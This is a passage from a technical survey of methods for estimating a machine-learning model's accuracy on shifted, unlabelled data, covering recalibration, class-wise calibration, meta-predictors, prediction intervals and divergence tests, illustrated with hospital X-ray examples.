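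These errors are often dangerous because they make a model look more accurate than it is. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that uncorrected average confidence was consistently higher than true performance on photographs, skin lesions and medical scans. Still, the objection doesn't establish how often such errors happen. Confidence does fall with accuracy under many shifts, or ATC could not have estimated accuracy to within a point on ImageNet.

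Later estimators try to meet the objection by adding information that the confidences alone do not contain.

### Recalibrating for the new inputs

Białek and colleagues use the inputs themselves. Their method, called PAPE (Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation), which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, is for two-class models on tabular data and assumes covariate shift. It works in three steps:

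1. Estimate importance weights for the source inputs.
2. Using the weighted source data and their labels, fit a new map from the model's score to the frequency of the positive class.
3. Apply the map to the model's scores on the target and compute the expected accuracy from the result.

In the example with two age groups, the first step would give the older patients at A a weight of 2 and the younger ones a weight of 0.5. The model is right 70% of the time among the reweighted patients, so a confidence of 80% becomes 70%, which is the true accuracy at B. Ordinary importance weighting would give the same estimate here. With small samples, PAPE's estimate should vary less, because it averages probabilities over the target inputs, while importance weighting averages labels of 0 or 1.

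Białek and colleagues ran their main test on US census data from all 50 states, with five types of model and five prediction tasks, such as whether a person's income is above a threshold. They trained the models on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on 2016 and tested the estimators on 2017 and 2018, in batches of 2,000 people. This gave 959 combinations of dataset and model and 36,557 batches. They divided each error in estimated accuracy by the amount that accuracy varies between random batches of that size. On this scale, even an estimator that always gave the model's true underlying accuracy would score about 0.8.

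| Estimator | Scaled error for accuracy |
|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy has not changed | 1.62 |
| ATC | 1.58 |
| DoC | 1.13 |
| Calibrated confidence, without weights | 1.08 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 |
| PAPE | 0.97 |

ATC was hardly better than assuming no change. PAPE did best, slightly ahead of importance weighting. The shifts were mostly mild, because the new data came from the same state only one or two years later, but PAPE's lead was larger in batches where performance had changed a lot.

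PAPE fully resolves the objection if its assumption holds and the weights are accurate, because it then doesn't rely on the model's calibration. Like importance weighting, it fails under concept shift and on inputs that never occurred in the source data. The weights are hard to estimate from many variables, so Białek and colleagues recommend the method for data with few variables, which excludes raw X-ray images.

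### Calibrating each class separately

A network trained on unbalanced data, such as skin lesions that are mostly harmless, tends to be overconfident when it predicts the common class and underconfident when it predicts a rare one. Using one temperature for all classes can make its average confidence match its overall accuracy without correcting either error.

For example, suppose that 80% of a model's source predictions are "harmless", with 90% confidence and 85% accuracy, and the other 20% are "melanoma", with 60% confidence and 80% accuracy. Average confidence and overall accuracy are then both 84%. If half of the predictions on the target are "melanoma" and each kind of prediction is right as often as before, accuracy falls to 82.5%, but average confidence falls to 75%.

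MOVAL, the tool that Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues developed, corrects this by fitting a separate temperature, confidence difference or ATC threshold for each predicted class. It can also average several such estimates into an ensemble. In the main medical test, they trained a network on one collection of skin-lesion images with seven classes and applied it to seven collections from other institutions. The average error in estimated accuracy was:

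- 20.8 points with raw average confidence
- 11.0 after temperature scaling
- 8.3 with ATC
- 6.0 with a separate ATC threshold for each class
- 3.9 with the MOVAL ensemble.

The last figure has a standard deviation of 3.8 points across the test collections, so the error was sometimes much larger than the average. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues also chose different combinations of methods for different tasks and measures. A hospital with a new task would have to choose without target labels. Measures other than accuracy were much harder to estimate. Over three classification tasks, the ensemble's estimates were off by 15.8 points for sensitivity (the share of cases that the model finds) and 24.1 points for precision (the share of its positive predictions that are right).

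MOVAL removes bias that is visible in the source data, so it helps with overconfidence that already existed at hospital A but not with overconfidence that first appears at hospital B. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues call the transfer of calibration "an assumption, not a guarantee" and recommend labelling a small target sample if the shift may be severe. They suggest treating strong disagreement between different confidence scores as a sign of such a shift.

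### Adding the spread over classes

Deng and colleagues combine confidence with the spread of the predictions over the classes, which they call dispersity. Their preferred measure is the nuclear norm of the table P of output probabilities, for n inputs and k classes:

score = (sum of the singular values of P) / √(min(n, k) · n).

The singular values measure how strongly the rows of the table point in each independent direction. With ten classes and many inputs, the score is 1 if the model is certain about every input and uses all classes equally. If it is certain but assigns every input to the same class, the score is 0.32, even though average confidence is still 100%. If it gives every class a probability of 10% for every input, the score is 0.1.

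Deng and colleagues computed the nuclear norm and eleven other scores for several networks on many shifted datasets, most of them made by adding blur, noise and similar corruptions to images. They measured how closely each score followed a straight-line relationship with true accuracy, using R², where 1 is a perfect fit. The nuclear norm averaged 0.984, ATC 0.891 and average confidence 0.863. For one network, a ConvNeXt on corrupted ImageNet images, ATC reached only 0.41 and the nuclear norm 0.97. These figures do not translate into points of error, because the nuclear norm gives an estimate of accuracy only after someone has fitted the line on datasets where the network's accuracy is known.

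Confidence optimal transport, which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2023, takes the spread of predictions across classes into account more directly. It assigns a label to every target input so that each label occurs as often as in the source data, and it chooses the assignment whose labels have the highest average probability under the model. That average is the estimated accuracy. If the model's predicted classes already occur at the source frequencies, every input can keep its predicted class and the estimate equals the model's average confidence; otherwise the estimate is lower.

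Suppose that half of the source patients have pneumonia, and that the model predicts pneumonia for 80 of 100 target films and no pneumonia for 20, always with 90% confidence. Thirty films must then change their label. Each of them adds 0.9 to the estimated number of errors, and each of the other 70 adds 0.1, so the estimated accuracy is 66% instead of 90%. The correction would be useful if the model had become biased towards pneumonia. But if pneumonia really is more common at hospital B and the model is right 90% of the time, the estimate is 24 points too low.

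Deng and colleagues tested their measures for this weakness on versions of the corrupted ImageNet data in which some classes were rarer than others. The measures that combine confidence and spread became less reliable once the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as frequent as the most common one. Average confidence and DoC still tracked accuracy well. Pneumonia prevalence differed about thirtyfold between hospitals, so adding the spread could make the estimate of the pneumonia model's accuracy worse. The spread also misses some confident errors. In the toy problem with the weaker sign, the model makes as many errors in one direction as in the other, so the spread of its predictions does not change.

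### Logits, gradients and distance

The softmax discards part of what the network computes. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of (2, 0) and (7, 5) both give a confidence of 0.88. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) found in *ALSA* that the discarded part can help identify wrong predictions. Their method places reference points, called anchors, among the logit vectors of the source data. Each anchor raises or lowers the score of nearby vectors, with less effect at greater distances. A sigmoid turns the total score into a probability that the prediction is right. The method learns each anchor's position, strength and reach from labelled source data, then averages the probabilities over the target data to estimate accuracy.

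ALSA assigns an input whose logits are far from every anchor the probability of a random guess, one divided by the number of classes. High confidence therefore does not raise the probability in a region where ALSA has no evidence, which partly answers the objection. But ALSA measures distance by the angle between logit vectors and ignores their length, so it treats logits of (2, 0) and (4, 0) as identical, even though their confidences are 0.88 and 0.98.

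On Office-31, a set of object pictures from three domains, ALSA's estimates were off by 7.8 points, against 38.7 for average confidence and 41.6 for ATC. On a network of scientific papers whose content changes over the years, the errors were 1.3 points for ALSA, 3.7 for DoC and 25.3 for ATC. ATC did better than ALSA on corrupted CIFAR images and on a new version of the ImageNet test set, where its error was 0.75 points and ALSA's was 3.2.

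Gradient norms, another proposal from 2025, rest on the idea that a model would have to change more to fit data it handles badly. One treats the model's own answer as the label and computes how strongly a training step would change the weights of the last layer. For one image and two classes, the size of that change is

√2 · (1 − c(x)) · ‖h(x)‖,

where ‖h(x)‖ is the length of the hidden representation just before the output. In this simple form, the gradient norm is again a measure of confidence, combined with the size of the representation. If the model is almost certain of a wrong answer, the gradient is close to zero, just as it would be for a right one.

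Some inputs are so unlike the training data that a model's confidence in its predictions on them means little. In *Distance Matters for Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) add a check that flags inputs too far from the expected training distribution, and report that accounting for distance makes the estimates significantly better. In the invented case from the start of this section, suppose 6% of the target images are above ATC's threshold but very far from the source data. Counting them as errors lowers the estimated accuracy from 76% to 70%.

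A distance check is meant to address the most obvious form of the objection, that a model can be highly confident about an entirely new kind of input. It does not help in the example with two age groups, because every patient at B resembles patients at A. It can also make the accuracy estimate too low if the distant inputs come from a new scanner that the model handles well.

### Asking another model

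FRAP, a method by Li, Zhao and colleagues, adds a second model, either CLIP or SigLIP. These large public models learned from images paired with text and can compare a picture with the name of each class. They are less specialized for the task than the original classifier, but were trained on a much wider range of images. FRAP first rescales the second model's outputs to match the classifier's probabilities on the target data as closely as possible. It then mixes the two sets of probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model. Each image's score measures how well the classifier's prediction agrees with the mixture. As in ATC, a threshold set on source data turns the scores into an estimate of accuracy.

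Across 18 groups of target datasets, FRAP's average error with CLIP was 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for a thresholded version of confidence optimal transport, 8.5 for ATC and 12.3 for average confidence. FRAP was the best method in 6 groups, four of which were variants of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its lead depends on those four, because over the other 14 groups its average error was 6.9 points, compared with 5.2 for thresholded optimal transport.

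It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from CLIP's knowledge. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced CLIP with a model that gave random probabilities, the error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's. Treating CLIP's answers as the true labels gave an error of 10.3 points.

Of all these repairs, adding a second model answers the objection most directly, because its predictions can contradict the first model's. In FRAP, however, an overconfident classifier still has much influence on the score. Suppose the classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 99%. If the general model gives it 60%, the score is 0.84. If the general model gives it 40%, and so rates the other answer as more likely, the score falls only to 0.76. Li, Zhao and colleagues also note that FRAP's success depends on how well the general model performs on the new data. On handwritten digits, FRAP's error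 with CLIP was 12.4 points, six times that of plain average confidence.

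## How is a meta-predictor trained to estimate performance on an unlabelled dataset?

The difference of confidences (DoC) assumes that accuracy falls by exactly as much as average confidence. A hospital group that has already used its model at several sites can measure the relation instead. Suppose it labelled a sample of films at four earlier hospitals and found these falls, in percentage points:

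| Hospital | Fall in average confidence | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 11 |

The best-fitting straight line through these figures predicts an accuracy loss of 1.4 times the fall in confidence. At a fifth hospital, which has no labels, the model's average confidence is 85%, down from 93% on the source data. The line predicts a loss of 11.2 points from the source accuracy of 90%, giving an estimated accuracy of 78.8%. DoC would give 82%.

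This line is a very small meta-predictor. Larger ones follow the same steps:

1. Collect many datasets with known labels. Together they form the meta-set.
2. Run the model on each dataset and summarize the result as a vector of fixed length. In the example, the vector is a single number, the fall in average confidence.
3. Use the labels to compute the model's true accuracy on each dataset.
4. Fit a regressor, a model that predicts a number, from the vectors to the accuracies.
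5. Compute the same kind of vector for the new dataset and apply the regressor to it.

Each dataset is one training example. If the four hospitals supplied 10,000 films each, the group would have four training examples, not 40,000, and the extra films would only make each of the four more precise. The third step needs labels for the whole meta-set, so the group must have labels from all four hospitals and can do without them only at the fifth, the target.

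The limit that Garg and colleagues proved still applies to meta-predictors. In the opacity example, a regressor fitted to covariate shifts would estimate accuracy at 77.75%, and one fitted to label shifts would estimate 86% for the same films. Choosing a meta-set therefore means making an assumption about the shift, even if it is left unstated.

### Predicting accuracy or predicting the confidence shift

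Estimating accuracy from an observed confidence shift requires running the model on the target inputs. A more ambitious meta-predictor would predict the confidence shift from a description of the dataset, such as "films from portable scanners in an intensive care unit, average age 70", so a hospital could use it before collecting any films. Its meta-set would need no ground-truth labels, because confidence shift can be computed without them. But converting the predicted shift into an accuracy would require labelled datasets and add a second source of error.

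There seems to be no published trial of this second task. In the closest study, *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can predict benchmark scores from descriptions. They collected 2,290 pairs of a description and a score from research papers. Each description covered the task, the data and the way of testing, but left out the dataset's name and any results. GPT-5 read the descriptions and predicted the scores of two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 100.

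GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 14.7 points for papers from 2023 and 2024, and 14.8 for papers from 2025. Always predicting the average score would have been off by 21.4 and 23.0 points. GPT-5 was much better at ranking, and usually identified the harder of two parts of the same benchmark when they differed widely in difficulty. On a small sample, seven doctoral students were off by 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always predicting the average. Difficulty can therefore be partly predicted from a description, but an error of 15 points is too large for an alarm with a tolerance of 5. GPT-5 and the students were also predicting scores, and a predictor of confidence shifts could do better or worse.

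A less direct method is to generate synthetic data from the description. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) did this with cancer records from the United States and Britain. It created synthetic records from partial knowledge of the British patients, then measured the models' performance on them. The estimates improved as the generator received information about more of the patients' features. Running a model on such records could also predict its confidence shift, though the prediction would depend on how realistic the records were.

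### From labelled domains to synthetic meta-sets

*Towards Algorithm-Agnostic Uncertainty Estimation* describes work from 2018 that predicted classifiers' accuracy from general features of a dataset in order to recommend one for a new problem. Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, applied the same approach to an already trained model used on new text.

Their main task was to classify reviews as positive or negative in 23 domains (21 Amazon product categories, Yelp and the film site IMDB). They trained a network on one domain, treated another as the unlabelled target, and used the rest as the meta-set. For each measure of shift, they fitted a straight line to predict the loss of accuracy from that measure. One measure was the fall in average confidence. Another was how easily a second classifier could tell source texts from target texts, using either the raw text or the network's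 hidden representations. They repeated the experiment in eight domains with part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The errors below are in percentage points.

| Measure of shift | Reviews, average error | Reviews, largest error | Tagging, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always predict the average loss) | 5.2 | 12.8 | 1.06 |
| Fall in calibrated confidence | 2.7 | 8.1 | 1.12 |
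| Telling raw texts apart | 2.5 | 8.2 | 1.24 |
| Telling hidden representations apart | 2.2 | 4.6 | 0.89 |

On reviews, every measure roughly halved the error. Three labelled domains were enough to reach an error that Elsahar and Gallé considered acceptable. On tagging, accuracy varied so little between domains that there was little to predict, and two of the three measures did worse than using the average loss as the prediction.

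They then added a tag to the start of every review, marking it as source or target. The tag has nothing to do with sentiment, but it makes any two domains trivial to tell apart. The raw-text measure took its maximum value for every pair of domains, so its error equalled that of always predicting the average loss, 4.4 points. The measure based on hidden representations was off by 4.6 points, although the tag affected it less in networks with more layers. Calibrated confidence was off by 2.8 points. A meta-predictor can thus fail because its summary reflects differences that don't matter for the task.

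Few organizations have 23 labelled domains, but they can make a meta-set by corrupting one labelled dataset in many ways. In *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Machine Learning Models*, Redyuk, Schelter and colleagues (2019) proposed a tool for people without machine-learning expertise that estimates how a pretrained model's performance changes on new data. Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann (2020) developed the approach further in *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data*. In their method, an engineer writes programs that imitate typical data errors and shifts. For hospital records, one program might delete some patients' ages.

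BBVA's *PerformancePredictor*, a public implementation, applies the corruptions to held-out labelled data, records the model's performance and percentiles of its outputs, and trains a regressor to predict the performance from the percentiles. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for a model rented through a cloud service. Schelter and colleagues' version raises an alarm when the predicted performance drops. They found its predictions reliable in most cases, and better than several alternatives even for data errors that were not among the programmed corruptions.

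Deng and Zheng (2020) extended synthetic meta-sets to images in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, under the name AutoEval. For a classifier of handwritten digits, they made 3,000 datasets from one set of labelled test images. For each dataset, they replaced the backgrounds with a patch of a random photograph and applied three of six changes, such as rotation or altered brightness. The original labels still applied because none of this changed which digit an image showed. They made 1,600 datasets of photographs in 12 classes in a similar way.

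They compared two regressors. The simpler one estimates performance as a linear function of the Fréchet distance between the hidden representations of the training data and those of the new dataset. The other is a small neural network that also receives the average hidden representation and a compressed description of how its components vary together. The table shows both regressors' estimates for five real datasets, in percent.

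| Target data | True accuracy | Straight line | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| USPS (scanned digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

Caltech shows why the distance alone is not enough. Its photographs have plain backgrounds, which makes them unlike the training images but easy to classify. The straight line predicts low accuracy for any large distance, so its estimate for Caltech is almost 14 points too low. The neural network can learn that a shift in one direction lowers accuracy and a shift in another does not, but it needs many more datasets than the line, which already worked well with 50.

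The neural network was tested on only five targets, and a much simpler method did better on some of them. Deng and Zheng also estimated accuracy as the share of images with a confidence above 0.7. On the three sets of photographs, this method had a root-mean-square error of 1.5 points, compared with 3.0 for the neural network. But on digits its error was 18.1 points, compared with 1.5 for the network. The simpler method was also sensitive to the threshold, since raising it to 0.9 increased the error on photographs to 7.0 points.

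The datasets in such a meta-set also vary less than their number suggests. All 3,000 digit datasets contain the same digits in the same proportions, so none shows label shift. A regressor trained on them cannot learn what happens when one class becomes thirty times as common, as pneumonia did between the two hospitals.

Later versions of AutoEval mostly changed the summary. Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Automated Model Evaluation*, reduce each dataset to one number and then fit a straight line. They start from the energy of each input, which at a temperature of 1 is

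E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Energy keeps some of what the softmax discards. Logits of (2, 0) and (7, 5) give the same confidence, but energies of −2.1 and −7.1. For a dataset of n inputs with average energy Ē, the summary works out as

log n + log((1/n) Σ exp(E(x_i) − Ē)).

The second term is zero if all inputs have the same energy and grows as the energies spread out. Peng and colleagues report that ranking datasets by this number closely matched ranking them by accuracy, with correlations above 0.98 for images and 0.84 for text. Because of the first term, halving the size of a dataset lowers the number by 0.69 even if accuracy stays the same. The datasets in the meta-set should therefore be the same size as the target.

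### Confidence profiles

Very different datasets can have the same average confidence. For example, four inputs with 70% confidence each have the same average as four with 40, 60, 80 and 100%. Fu, Ye and colleagues therefore use the whole distribution of confidences, which they call the confidence profile, in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023). They studied language models that learn a task from three to five solved examples in the prompt, without further training.

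The profile is built from the confidence scores for all the inputs, sorted from lowest to highest. It is a vector of the scores at evenly spaced positions in the sorted list, interpolated between neighbours where necessary. With 100 positions, the 30th number in the vector is roughly the score that 30% of the inputs fall below. The vector has the same length for a dataset of 200 questions as for one of 1,000, so the same regressor can take vectors from both as input.

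For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability of the chosen answer divided by the total probability of all the options. For open-ended questions, it is the sum of the log-probabilities of the words or pieces of words the model generates. This sum is negative, so it can't be used directly as an estimate of accuracy, but a regressor can still learn to predict accuracy from it.

The profile contains most of the information that the simpler estimators use. For multiple-choice questions, the mean of its entries is close to the average confidence, and the position where the entries cross a threshold gives the average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimate. A regressor trained on profiles can learn either rule, or a different one if another rule fits the meta-set better.

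Fu and colleagues tested this on 91 datasets with four language models, LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B, OPT-6.7B and OPT-13B, which are small and old by current standards. The datasets came in three collections: 57 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam; 21 other multiple-choice datasets; and 13 sets of closed-book questions, which the model answers freely from memory. They combined each dataset with 60 or 150 prompts, which gave 42,360 observations of a model's accuracy. But using more prompts per dataset doesn't make up for having few datasets. They trained on four fifths of the datasets in a collection and tested on the rest, so for closed-book questions the meta-predictor learned from only about ten datasets.

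They tried three regressors: a small neural network, the average of the three nearest datasets, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The table gives the best regressor's estimation error in each setting, with the best simple method's error in brackets.

| Language model | MMLU | Other multiple choice | Closed-book questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.4 (5.3) | 5.2 (6.3) | 6.3 (11.6) |
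| LLaMA-13B | 5.0 (5.1) | 11.0 (8.6) | 8.1 (13.1) |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.8 (3.5) | 2.6 (4.6) | 6.5 (8.4) |
| OPT-13B | 4.5 (4.3) | 2.5 (2.7) | 5.8 (18.0) |

The meta-predictor beat the other methods in 8 of the 12 settings. Choosing the best of three regressors afterwards could have made it look better than it is, but XGBoost alone also won in the same eight. Four of these wins were on closed-book questions, where the alternatives were weak. Average confidence and temperature scaling do not apply to free-form answers, which left only ATC, whose error was above 30 points, and the average accuracy of the training datasets.

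In three of the four failures, all on MMLU, the best method was to ignore the new dataset and predict the average accuracy of the training datasets. The two OPT models got about 27% of MMLU questions right, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Their accuracy hardly varied between subjects, so the average was hard to beat, and an error of 4 points here doesn't show that a method can recognize failure. The fourth failure, LLaMA-13B on the other multiple-choice datasets, is more worrying because accuracy there varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. The meta-predictor was off by 11.0 points, while plain average confidence was off by 8.6.

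Fu and colleagues also compared the meta-predictor with labelling a few target examples and counting the right answers. On average, its estimates were about as accurate as those from 40 labelled examples per task. This agrees with a simple calculation in which an estimate from 40 labelled examples is off by about 6 points on average if the model is right 35% of the time. The meta-predictor was as accurate as 128 labelled examples in the two best settings, but only 8 in the two worst. For a single new dataset, labelling 40 examples may be easier than building a meta-set. The meta-predictor saves work when there are many datasets to check or when each label needs an expert.

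Confidence profiles worked better than summaries of the hidden representations. Over all settings and regressors, the error was 6.27 points with profiles, 8.34 with the average representation of each dataset, compressed to fewer dimensions, and 7.36 with both combined. There were exceptions, such as LLaMA-7B on MMLU, where XGBoost with representations had an error of 4.5 points and would have succeeded where profiles failed.

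More unlabelled data reduced the error, from 3.9 points with 200 inputs to 2.6 with 1,000 for OPT-13B on the other multiple-choice datasets. The number of positions in the profile made little difference. The meta-predictor was much worse at comparing prompts for the same dataset. On average, choosing the prompt with the highest predicted accuracy achieved only 15.6% of the improvement that the best prompt would have brought.

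### Estimating the accuracy of new models

Each of these meta-predictors works for only one model, so a hospital that replaces its model has to measure the new one's accuracy on the whole meta-set and fit the regressor again. Pham, Huynh and colleagues try to shorten this step in *Learning to Evaluate* (KDD 2026) with MetaEvaluator, which learns from a pool of reference models and then adapts quickly to a new one. They tested it on image classification and on text-to-SQL, which turns a question into a database query.

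MetaEvaluator summarizes a dataset by three distances between the model's hidden representations of its training data and of the new data. The Fréchet distance detects overall changes, the Mahalanobis distance emphasizes rare inputs, and the sliced Wasserstein distance detects changes in particular directions. A small neural network estimates accuracy from these distances. The same distances can mean a large drop in accuracy for a fragile model and a small one for a robust model, so the network also receives a context vector of 512 numbers specific to the model.

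Training alternates between two stages. The algorithm first adjusts each reference model's context vector to reduce errors on one part of the meta-set, keeping the shared network fixed. It then adjusts the shared network on another part, keeping the context vectors fixed. For a new model, the algorithm starts with a fresh context vector and adjusts only that, in about three steps. This takes one or two minutes per model, compared with about three hours for methods that retrain.

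The meta-set consists of 30,000 datasets of 10,000 examples each, sampled from 3.4 million database questions and 2.5 million images that other AI models generated. Each column of the table gives the average estimation error for five new models. The black-box models, which include GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, output only text, so Pham and colleagues computed the distances from that text with a separate language model, BERT.

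| Method | Text-to-SQL | Images | Black-box models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaEvaluator | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Average of the most similar labelled datasets | 9.7 | 9.7 | – |
| Redyuk and colleagues | – | – | 10.9 |
| AutoEval | 12.0 | 11.8 | – |
| DoC | 15.9 | 16.6 | 16.8 |
| ATC | 17.7 | 17.5 | 17.9 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the context vector. Pham and colleagues tested other standard ways of adapting to a new model while keeping the distances, the network and the meta-set the same. In this comparison, the alternatives had errors between 8.2 and 12.5 points, and their own method had an error of 3.3 points.

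Although the system is described as label-free, adapting the context vector to a new model requires that model's true accuracy on labelled datasets. The synthetic corpus already has these labels, and they can be reused for every new model without further annotation. For a new kind of task, such as reading chest X-rays, someone would first have to build a corpus of X-rays labelled with the correct diagnoses.

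It is also unclear how far the results apply to data unlike that corpus. The two parts of the meta-set used in training are random splits of the same corpus, so the evaluator is never tested during training on data from elsewhere. The final tests included real benchmarks, such as the database questions of BIRD. But Pham and colleagues took the seed images for their corpus from existing vision benchmarks and modelled some of the noise in its questions on BIRD, so the test data may have been more familiar to the evaluator than images from a new hospital would be.

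In the paper's robustness test, the error rose when the test conditions were less familiar. It was 3.1 points when the reference pool covered at least three quarters of the architectures under test, and 7.5 when it covered less than a quarter. Reducing the coverage of the corpus to a quarter or less raised the error to 6.8 points. The two higher errors are about twice the headline figure, but still lower than those of the other methods in the main comparison.

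MetaEvaluator measures distances between the new data and the model's training data, but the makers of black-box models such as GPT-5.1 do not publish their training data, and Pham and colleagues do not explain what they used instead. DoC and ATC normally need the model's confidences, which text alone does not provide, so their large errors in the last column are weak evidence against them.

### Prediction intervals

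A hospital cannot tell from an average error of 4 points how far off its own estimate is. Rosenfeld and Garg object that estimators of this kind can be good on average over many shifts but give no sign of how good a particular estimate is. They found that large overestimates of accuracy are fairly common, and that they grow as the true error rises. With a prediction interval, such as 81% plus or minus 6 points, the hospital would at least know how much to trust the estimate.

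The usual statistical margin is far too narrow for a meta-predictor's estimate because it covers only random sampling variation. With 10,000 films and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 0.4 points, and it shrinks further as films are added. Most of the error in the estimate comes from the shift, which a larger sample doesn't remove.

Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*, use three models. The first classifies the inputs, the second (the meta-predictor) estimates the first one's accuracy, and the third estimates how far off that estimate is likely to be. Each training example for the third model is a complete simulated shift, with a classifier, a meta-predictor, a new dataset and the difference between estimated and true accuracy. The third model's inputs include changes in the classifier's confidence and, most usefully, how well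 other classifiers can tell old data from new.

For a true estimation error δ and an interval of plus or minus u, they define the cost as

α · max(δ − u, 0) + (1 − α) · max(u − δ, 0).

If α is 0.9 and the estimate is off by 6 points, the loss is 1.8 for an interval of ±4 and 0.2 for one of ±8. The loss is therefore nine times as large for an interval that is too narrow as for one that is too wide by the same amount. The expected loss is lowest when the error stays within the interval 90% of the time.

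Elder and colleagues used 15 tabular datasets, such as bank and credit records. They trained the third model on 14 and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. To simulate shifts for training, they chose one variable, split the records at a threshold and changed the proportions of the two groups. For a more realistic test, they removed 50 to 70% of the records most similar, or least similar, to a randomly chosen one. The table gives their main meta-predictor's average cost over values of α from 0.5 to 0.95.

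| Interval | Same kind of shift as in training | More realistic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the standard error | 2.41 | 1.75 |
| One fixed width, tuned on the other datasets | 1.83 | 1.16 |
| Width predicted by the third model | 1.33 | 0.97 |

On the more realistic shifts, about three quarters of the improvement came from tuning a fixed interval width on simulated shifts, which is much simpler than training a third model. Elder and colleagues report only cost-function values, not how often the intervals contained the true accuracy, so a hospital can't tell from their results whether a 90% interval would be right 90% of the time.

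A hospital group with enough labelled sites can get an interval with a known success rate more directly. Suppose it has 19 hospitals that it did not use to fit the meta-predictor, and it takes the largest of their 19 estimation errors as its margin. If the next hospital is like a random draw from the same population, the chance that its error stays within the margin is at least 19 in 20, or 95%. With nine hospitals, the chance is at least 90%. Here, too, each dataset counts as one example, however many films it contains.

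Both kinds of interval assume that the new shift resembles the earlier ones. Elder and colleagues simulated only covariate shift, and a pure concept shift would not widen their interval.

### Shifts outside the meta-set

A regressor outputs an estimate for any vector, including one unlike everything in its meta-set. Deng and Zheng acknowledge that if the new dataset had entirely different classes, AutoEval would still output an accuracy, which would be clearly incorrect. Another such case they give is a dataset made up only of ambiguous or deliberately misleading images.

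The kind of error depends on the regressor. One that averages the accuracies on the nearest datasets, as in one of Fu and colleagues' versions, can never predict an accuracy below the lowest in the meta-set. If the lowest is 60%, a model that is right only 30% of the time will still get an estimate of at least 60%. A straight line can predict lower accuracies, but it can also predict impossible ones. The line from the start of this section would predict an accuracy of −8% for a 70-point fall in confidence, which can happen when there are many classes.

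The evidence on moderately new shifts is mixed. When Deng and Zheng altered their three sets of photographs in ways left out of the meta-set, such as cutting out patches or shearing the images, the neural network's estimates remained reasonably good. But *Performance Prediction Under Dataset Shift* (2022), which used ten tabular datasets, found that meta-predictors based on measures of shift did not carry over to new domains. Models that learned to predict the classifier's errors did consistently better. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) fitted its predictors on synthetic shifts and tested them on natural ones, which is a harder test than holding out part of a synthetic meta-set.

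The same problem arises with unfamiliar models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a language model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones, using a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. The predictions are unreliable when the model's strengths and weaknesses don't resemble those of any other model in the table. The paper proposes adding information about the model itself, such as its size, architecture and training data.

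A hospital can check whether its new dataset is unusual by comparing the dataset's vector with those in the meta-set, and withhold the estimate if none is close. Deng and Zheng suggest using out-of-distribution detection for this. In the example with four hospitals, a 20-point fall in confidence would be a reason to label some films instead of extending the line. But the check only finds shifts that change the summary, so it would miss a pure concept shift.

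## How do divergence tests compare hidden representations?

A meta-predictor needs many datasets on which the model's accuracy is known. A hospital that has only its own unlabelled films and a sample of source films can still use a divergence test to check whether the model's hidden representations have the same distribution in both. The test can show that the representations have changed, but not that accuracy has fallen.

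Most such tests follow the same steps:

1. Keep the network's weights fixed and choose a layer.
2. Run the source and target inputs through the network and store the activations at that layer.
3. Reduce each vector of activations to fewer numbers.
4. Compute a divergence between the two sets of vectors.
5. Raise an alarm if the divergence exceeds a threshold.

In many image networks, an intermediate layer produces a grid of values for each feature, and averaging over the grid leaves one number per feature. Principal component analysis (PCA) can then keep only the directions in which the source vectors vary most, but this may discard the change that the test should detect. For example, if a feature responds to pacemakers and no source X-ray shows one, that feature barely varies on the source data, so PCA drops it.

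A permutation test finds the threshold from the two samples. If both come from the same distribution, it doesn't matter which films belong to which hospital. The test therefore pools the films, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recomputes the divergence and repeats this hundreds of times. The p-value is the share of random divisions whose divergence is at least as large as the one between the two hospitals. A p-value below 5% usually triggers an alarm.

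Suppose an activation is 1, 2 and 3 on three films from the source hospital and 6, 7 and 8 on three from the target hospital, and the divergence is the difference between the two means. Of the 20 ways to divide the six films into two groups of three, two give a difference as large as the real one. The p-value is therefore 10%, and the test raises no alarm even though the samples don't overlap. With four films from each hospital, complete separation gives a p-value of 2 in 70, or 2.9%.

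The hospital can also set a threshold using held-out source films. It draws many batches the size of the target sample, measures each batch's divergence from the reference sample, and uses, say, the 99th percentile of those divergences as the threshold. If the batches come from different weeks at hospital A, the threshold will allow for ordinary differences between weeks, which a permutation test would count as a change.

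### Distances based on means and spreads

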